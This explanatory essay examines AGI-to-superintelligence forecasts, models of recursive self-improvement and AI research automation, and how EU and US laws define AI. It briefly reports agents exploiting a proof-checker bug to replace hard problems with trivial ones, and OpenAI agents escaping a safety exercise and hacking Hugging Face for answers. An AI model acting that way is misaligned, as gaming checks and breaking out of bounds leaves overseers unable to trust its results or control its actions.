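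The AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply an even shorter interval. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and AI better than top experts at virtually everything has up to a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, the forecasters must think the second could follow the first within months. Their interval starts from a narrower ability than Müller and Bostrom's, so the two figures measure different things.

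### Whether current methods are enough

In a survey of 475 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far away, but the question was about whether a particular method would work, not when AGI would arrive.

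Besides making models larger, developers have since trained them to reason at length and given them tools and ways of managing their own notes. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on such additions. It is unclear whether these count as scaling up the approaches of early 2025 or as new approaches. Those in the 76% could therefore have been right about scaling and still be surprised by how soon AGI arrives.

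An October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both methods and dates. Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they were enough. These figures don't show that opinion has shifted since 2025, because Cybernews used a different question and a much smaller sample.

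Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that standard, 22.3% of the 103 respondents said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Those three groups total 68 people. Since 54 respondents said that AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 19 of the 68 must have said so too, and they either expect the breakthrough within five years or think that it has already happened.

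## The step from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasters put the interval between AGI and superintelligence anywhere from a few months to more than 30 years. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about what will happen once AI systems do AI research. The interval could be very short if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if improvements get harder to find, the world could go decades without anything much better than human-level systems.

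### Four routes

*From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and 13 co-authors at Google DeepMind, studies the step from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). One co-author is Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI. The paper defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which it equates with Level 2 on the company's grid. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually all areas of human activity. For example, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

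This standard is far higher than Bostrom's, which compares the system with humans rather than whole research fields. A system that matched the best specialist in every field would arguably meet Bostrom's definition, but Genewein and his co-authors would place it between AGI and superintelligence. Two forecasters who agree about the pace of progress could therefore give intervals that differ by years because they use different definitions.

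The paper describes four routes from one stage to the other:

1. Developers keep scaling up computing power, models and data.
2. Researchers find new methods that replace or greatly change today's large pretrained networks.
3. Many AGI systems work together, as people do in a company or a market, and achieve more as a group than any member could alone.
4. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still.

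The routes can operate at the same time and reinforce one another. Only the fourth is Good's intelligence explosion, so superintelligence could arrive by another route even if his argument fails.

For the first route, Genewein and his co-authors estimate how fast "effective compute" is growing. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. Multiplying the three gains gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would be enough to run ten billion copies of a system for every copy that runs today, which is more copies than there are people. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence.

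The spending growth in this estimate cannot last, because growth of 2.5 times a year for ten years would multiply spending by about 9,500, far more than the world economy could pay for. The paper allows for this and calculates that cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would still cut the cost of running a given AI system by a factor of four each year, or about a million in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost just under $1,000. But it is unclear what a million copies of the same system could do together. Human organisations gain a lot from having members who know different things, and the paper leaves open how far identical systems can gain in the same way.

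### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good compressed his argument for an intelligence explosion into a sentence or two. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. People designed the first machine, so a machine better than any that people can design is also better than the first machine.
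5. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, the third, and so on.
6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 has a gap because Good's machine surpasses any individual, while teams design modern AI systems. A machine could be better than any one designer and still do the job worse than a company that employs thousands of them. Copying mostly solves this problem, because a company that has one such machine can soon run many.

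The gap between steps 5 and 6 is more serious. An endless series of improvements doesn't have to add up to much. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Each improvement could also take longer to find than the last. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or if something else slows or stops the self-improvement loop.

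### A model of software progress

A simple growth model shows what the argument needs. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let R be the amount of research. Then:

growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

The growth rate is the proportion by which S rises in a given time, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra research helps. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas run out. If b is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless the amount of research increases.

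Now suppose AI systems do all the research. On a fixed set of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), and progress accelerates only if a is greater than b, meaning that the extra research more than offsets the growing difficulty.

Small differences between a and b have large effects. If a − b is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If it is −0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long.

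| a − b | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | about 70 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 42 months | about 242 months |

After ten doublings, the same chips do 1,024 times as much work. This takes just under six years in the first row and about 20 years in the last.

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 93 months. No physical process does that, so the model has to fail at some point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. The thirtieth doubling in the first row takes less than a week. If developers still needed months to train each new model, progress would become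 slower than the formula predicts well before then. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so progress could still be very fast even if an infinite result is ruled out.

The model makes other strong assumptions. It holds hardware fixed, but companies keep buying chips, which would speed up progress. It also assumes that AI does all the research, that experiments never delay the research, and that a and b stay constant.

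It also tracks efficiency rather than intelligence. To translate one into the other, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Their estimate implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so ten doublings would add about 45. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. An advance nearly three times as large would be enormous, but nobody knows whether it would amount to superintelligence, because the index has no defined threshold for it.

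### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists can estimate the ratio of a to b, known as the return to research, from past data. If S has grown at a steady rate, then R^a and S^b must have grown equally fast, so a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research. In the simple model, progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research input at about 1, which is at the boundary. They take an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they estimate that research input, mainly staff and chips for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. Both figures are uncertain. Other estimates they cite put efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1. But research input may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing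 used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

People often cite Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that research gets harder. *From AGI to ASI* quotes an estimate that keeping it going takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort, while the number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times. By this measure, the return to research on chips was about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort brought about five doublings of the number of transistors. Ideas got harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent acceleration if chips had been able to do the research themselves.

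*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a higher estimate for AI. The paper drew wide attention in September 2026 because of its 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They cite historical data from three areas of AI research that give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. They calculate that if AI fully automated the research and similar returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months.

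The simple model gives a similar answer. If efficiency triples each year at first, b is 1, and a is 1.55, the middle of its range, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 18 months. The same rise takes 11 months with a at the top of its range and about four years with a at the bottom. A government preparing for an intelligence explosion would plan very differently for 11 months than for four years, and the historical data do not show which to expect.

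### From better models to more research

These calculations assume that research input rises in proportion to software, but it rises more slowly while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity. They calculate that, with a return to research of 1, each point must raise productivity by at least 15% for progress to speed up without any growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

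Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. They start from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported. Studies had found no clear benefit from AI in early 2025, and Claude had gained 16 points since then. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up. They also think that the engineers overestimated the benefit, and that total research output rises by less than researchers' productivity. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening.

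The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, so the recent gain per point could be higher. For example, if Claude had doubled engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, each of those last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

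Their result is compatible with the later estimate by Lifland and colleagues that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. AI can greatly speed up research while the company also hires people and buys chips, but the acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without the new hires and chips.

These claims are easy to confuse because people define the terms differently. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading figures in the industry were saying in August that the singularity had arrived, meaning the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. AI already meets that description if it helps engineers write code a little faster. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is very unlikely given Ord's argument. Hinton and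 his co-authors use the term to mean years of progress in months or less. Their definition is the most useful for policy, because progress that fast would be dangerous even if growth later levelled off.

### Evidence on AI doing AI research

The September paper opens with figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

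A 26% share has a modest direct effect. If AI did that work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect grows sharply as the share approaches 100%. By the same arithmetic, automating 90% of the work would make research ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it 100 times as fast. A rapid rise from 1% to 26% is therefore weak evidence of when an explosion might begin, because that depends on the last and probably hardest tasks. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development also notes that the company used its own models to make the ratings.

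Other company figures show heavy use of AI. According to 董, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably would not spend this much on tools that didn't help. But code and spending are inputs, and they don't measure how many of the resulting ideas improved a model.

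Evidence on research judgement is more relevant, because choosing what to try is often seen as the part of research that AI will find hardest. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which a preview of the Mythos model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. They also report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

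METR ran a more independent test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made 82 improvements, averaging about 4% each, which together made training 33 times as fast, while AI agents had made only small contributions. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each in computing. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, so the models started at a difficult point.

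Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but people still have to pick the fruit higher up, so the early gains would be impressive and then stop. If each new model can reach a higher branch, though, the gains continue. The outcome depends on whether the robot's reach grows faster than the low fruit runs out, which is again the race between a and b.

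Outsiders can't settle the question with public data. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for research. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Hinton and his co-authors want governments to place auditors inside the companies and require them to report such measures, including the share of research that is automated and the pace of progress.

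### Computing power, experiments and feedback

According to InfoCom, Hinton and his co-authors accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Computing power is the most important of these constraints, because AI researchers still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips could have far more ideas than they could test.

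How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can, better researchers will choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. But if every advance needs a fixed amount of testing, adding researchers soon stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure this from differences in wages and computing prices. They suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

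An intelligence explosion can also end quickly if AI can't improve one part of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half of the computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one step by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the other, the total falls only by about half. Further improvements to the faster step would barely reduce the total, however quickly AI finds them.

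Growing revenue could ease the shortage of chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which in turn produces better models. This loop is slower than one that depends on software alone, because factories and power stations take years to build. It can also meet political opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 US data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

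*From AGI to ASI* considers seven possible bottlenecks: data, money and natural resources, the limits of neural networks, research getting harder, an "abstraction barrier", evaluation, and a deliberate slowdown. It suggests ways around each and leaves open which will matter. On research getting harder, it points out that a company could have 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year's growth in effective compute, whereas training human researchers takes many years. This is a good answer to a shortage of researchers, but progress could still be limited by a shortage of experiments.

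The abstraction barrier was proposed by Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's co-authors, who suspects that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. The paper considers it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it had the same amount of training text but only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. That is a very demanding test, since no person of that time could have done it either. Demis Hassabis suggests a fairer one, which is whether an AI system with the information that Einstein had could find general relativity. He said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no. If the barrier is real, AI would have to learn new concepts from the physical world, and there is a limit to how fast physical experiments can be done.

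Evaluation is a bottleneck because a system can improve itself only if there is a way to tell which changes are improvements. In a case study the paper describes, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread, and the scores no longer measured mathematical ability. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Scores could become misleading in AI research too, where a loop that rewards high benchmark scores may produce systems that score well without becoming more capable. People can still catch such errors, but that becomes harder when they can no longer judge the work themselves.

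### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a sudden transformation. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects over decades. They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around it. Adoption is even slower in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

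They also question the idea of superintelligence. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and AI will make its users more capable too, so we learn little about who will be in control by comparing an AI system with unaided humans. *From AGI to ASI* considers a definition that would meet this objection, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. The paper sets this definition aside partly because it may be much harder to satisfy.

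The evidence on adoption mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, among other critics, have replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. A stronger reply is that an intelligence explosion would not need wide adoption. The companies that build the models would themselves use them for AI research, and the 100-fold rise at OpenAI suggests that adoption within such companies takes months. Hospitals and law firms could go on working as before while the models improved very quickly.

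Slow adoption would still limit what those models did to the rest of the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. For drugs and power stations, that would also require fast trials and construction. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore much stronger against rapid change across the economy than against rapid change inside AI companies. But slow adoption wouldn't prevent every danger, because a company or government with sole access to far better systems could gain power over others before most firms had changed anything.

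### Does superintelligence need AGI first?

By definition, superintelligence cannot come before AGI, but AGI doesn't have to cause it. The feedback loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A system could therefore start an intelligence explosion even if it were bad at other tasks, such as organising a bathroom renovation.

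The outcome would then depend on how widely the gains spread. The narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep what they learn. Its successors could then close the remaining gaps quickly, and AGI and superintelligence would arrive almost together. Alternatively, progress might be fast in mathematics, software and other fields where a computer can check the answer, but slow elsewhere. There could then be systems far better than any person in a dozen sciences, but no AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

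Past superhuman systems give some support to both possibilities. AlphaGo only ever learned to play Go, but its method worked for other games too. A later system, AlphaZero, became superhuman at chess and shogi as well by playing against itself, using search to find better moves than its network would have chosen, and training the network on the results. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that language models could improve in a similar way, by thinking at length about a problem and then training on their best answers. But the rules of a board game settle who won, and nobody has a comparable test for a legal strategy or a plan for a new hospital.

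## How an EU law, a US order and a US bill define the AI they cover

A law has to specify which systems it covers, even though researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. The European Union's AI Act first sorted systems by purpose, and its drafters later added a category for general models, with a threshold based on the computing used to train them. A US executive order of September 2026 uses "super intelligence", the name of the last stage, for all AI. A bill before the US Congress would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on large models until a regulator can review them.

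### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not.

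Sorting by purpose makes less sense for a system that is neither narrow nor AGI, because it can have many purposes. Since 2020, OpenAI had been offering access to its language model GPT-3, which customers could use to write adverts, summarise documents or rank job applicants. Because GPT-3 had no single intended purpose, the high-risk duties would not have applied to OpenAI. A small firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool would have had to meet them instead, including duties concerning training data it had never seen.

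The proposal made some provision for new technology by allowing the Commission to add to the high-risk list later. But the Commission could add only further uses, which would not have helped with a model that had no particular use.

The rules for general-purpose AI changed several times during the negotiations:

| Date | Whose text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission | no rules for it |
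| November 2021 | Slovenia, which was chairing the governments' talks | exempt, unless someone gives it a purpose that the law covers |
| December 2022 | Council of the EU, which represents the governments | duties for systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | European Parliament | duties for all "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks |
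| December 2023 | negotiators for all three institutions | duties for all general-purpose models, and extra duties for those with "systemic risk" |

The governments therefore first responded to general systems by exempting them. That exemption was hard to keep because only the developer of a general model can document how it was trained or correct a fault in it, and the developer's customers often could not have complied with rules that applied only to them. ChatGPT also made the exemption hard to keep. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position, and millions of people were soon using a system that fit no category in the original proposal.

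The final law defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't require human-level performance, so it covers the general but uneven systems that have no name in the three-stage frame. Developers of all such models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data.

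The developer of a model with systemic risk has further duties. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The dangers listed in the preamble range from help with chemical weapons to bias and discrimination, so the same duties cover subjects from both AI safety and AI ethics.

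Earlier attention to general systems would probably have changed who had duties under the law. If the 2021 proposal had distinguished models from their uses, the negotiators would have had more than two years to work out what duties a developer has to its customers. Instead, they settled the main rules for models in the last weeks of the talks, after France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation in November 2023. The law might not have taken effect much sooner, though, because the institutions also had to agree on its other rules, including those on police use of facial recognition.

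Early attention would not have produced a good threshold. GPT-3, the leading language model when the Commission was drafting its proposal, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A threshold just below that would have singled out the most advanced model of 2020, but in its 2025 guidelines the Commission used 10^23 merely as a sign that a model was general-purpose.

The case partly supports Glenn's charge that governments wrote principles for narrow AI and neglected what came next. But the drafters could have avoided the problem without foreseeing AGI, because GPT-3 was already available. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, asked the EU to cover general-purpose systems. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar request with the support of prominent ethics researchers, including Timnit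 Gebru. The two groups had different concerns about AI, but both wanted developers of general models to have duties.

### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies do not have to rewrite older documents.

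The order renames AI but keeps its existing legal definition. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes narrow AI such as chess programs and spam filters, which decide which messages reach an inbox. Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence", the name of the last stage in the three-stage frame, for all AI systems.

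The administration justifies the new name by saying that the old one undersells the technology. The order's opening section claims that today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and help people achieve what was previously impossible. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. Neither explanation requires any AI system to have surpassed people in most domains.

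The order has little immediate legal effect. It changes no statute, puts no obligations on private companies and contains no penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump has talked as if the order did more. In October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY".

The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit a proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any changes needed in existing statutes. It doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and the administration does not appear to have done so by the start of December. On the day of the deadline, Trump complained in a post that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial", and claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon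 make the new term mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, which reported the post, does not mention a new definition.

If the definition of "super intelligence" stays as broad as it is now, it will still include spam filters, and the term won't indicate how capable a system is. But if it becomes as demanding as Bostrom's and replaces the definition of AI in existing laws, those laws might no longer apply to any system now in use. According to Mondaq, the laws affected could include those that authorise federal work on AI standards and research.

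The order also calls for a definition that reflects the capabilities in its opening section, which would be hard to test. Helping people do what was previously impossible describes useful tools in general, including the microscope. Bostrom's definition is also vague, but it at least compares the system's performance with people's.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order the next day requiring state agencies to keep using the term "Artificial Intelligence" regardless of federal terminology, unless the law requires otherwise. In the order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, Newsom accuses the federal government of using a new name to distract from its failure to address security and safety risks. His order doesn't define AI either. The same chatbot can now be called "super intelligence" in a federal report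 and "artificial intelligence" in a Californian one, even if both reports describe the same capabilities.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and later introduced it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill concerns AI more capable than existing systems, but its sponsors used the behaviour of existing systems to argue for it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement cited an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment.

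The bill contains a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause that works differently. Whether the ban covers a system depends on what the system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, gives two ways for a system to qualify. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and do so "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Or it can be able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The sponsors wrote this summary before they introduced the bill, so the wording now before Congress may differ.

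The first part of the definition is much closer to AGI than to superintelligence. Matching people in a broad range of domains falls far short of Bostrom's definition, and short even of most definitions of AGI, which cover most cognitive tasks. The summary also does not specify which people a system must match. If they are ordinary adults, a model that equals them in writing, mathematics, programming and general knowledge might already qualify.

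The definition also includes any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach this level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% without further training when testers switched to a different harness, which is surely an easy modification. A regulator could use results like these to argue that Astra falls under the ban. The bill would have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

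Under the second part of the definition, a system could be poor at most human tasks and still qualify if its skills in hacking, persuasion and planning were enough to take control from people. This part better fits the sponsors' aim of preventing machines that people can't control, but it is hard to apply before the harm occurs. Testers can check whether a system can break into a simulated network, but they would have to infer from many smaller results like that whether it could disempower humanity.

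Vagueness matters more here than in a survey question, because anyone who violates the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could receive the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. US courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether a new model will match "human cognitive performance".

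The temporary pause would last until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The sponsors' summary applies it to "advanced AI development" without giving a figure, but Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The regulator could approve models above that threshold, but superintelligent models would stay banned however little computing their training took.

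As of November, both versions of the bill were in committee. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form the party's work on AI will take. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

### Training compute as a substitute for stages

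GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would be above the threshold for the pause. OpenAI has never published a figure for its training, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. The estimate rests on unofficial reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and OpenAI probably got about a third of that in practice. Taking 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, and a utilisation of 34%:

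25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25

Training compute is easy to verify because it follows from a few physical quantities. A company knows how many chips it rented and for how long, and an inspector can check those numbers against invoices and electricity bills. The company can also calculate training compute before training begins. A rule that stops development in advance needs a measure like this, because nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. But verification requires access to the company's records. Outsiders don't have those records for GPT-4, so its training compute is still an estimate years later.

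Training compute is a poor sign of which stage a system has reached. GPT-4, which scored 27% on the ten-ability scale, is on the same side of the threshold as Astra, which some people call AGI. AlphaFold is superhuman at its one task, yet its training took far less than 10^25 operations. Even among one company's language models, more compute does not always mean more ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements made after training, such as longer thinking time or a better harness.

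The relation between compute and ability also changes over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate used in *From AGI to ASI*, a developer could match GPT-4 after one year with about 7 × 10^24 operations, already below the threshold. After three years, about 7 × 10^23 would be enough, less than a tenth of the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore stops covering some systems as capable as those it once covered. Meanwhile, as companies buy more chips, more of their models exceed it. When the EU agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission said that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it.

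The EU's drafters acknowledged some of these problems. In the preamble to the AI Act, they call compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the law took effect. They expected the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks. In 2023, the Commission explained the threshold by saying that people did not yet understand the abilities of models trained with more than 10^25 operations well enough. On this argument, the threshold only has to select models that deserve a closer look, and the required tests can then identify the dangerous ones.

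Sanders and Casar have argued publicly for the pause, but their announcement and summary do not explain why compute should be the measure. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control". They could borrow the EU's reasoning, since their pause is also meant to give a regulator time to examine models. But that reasoning is weaker support for a pause, because catching a harmless model by mistake has worse consequences for its developer. Under the EU law, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and can try to have the model exempted, while under the US bill it has to stop work until the government has set up a new agency.

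S. 2938, an earlier US bill introduced in 2025, uses a higher threshold for a milder purpose. It would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence about the risks of AI.

| Text | Threshold | Consequence for a model above it | Is GPT-4 above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | testing, risk reduction, incident reports | yes |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | federal testing programme | no |
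| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | no development until a regulator can review it | yes |

According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, S. 2938 defines superintelligence separately, by features that include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. This standard is stricter than matching people, so a system could fall under the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill without being superintelligent under S. 2938.

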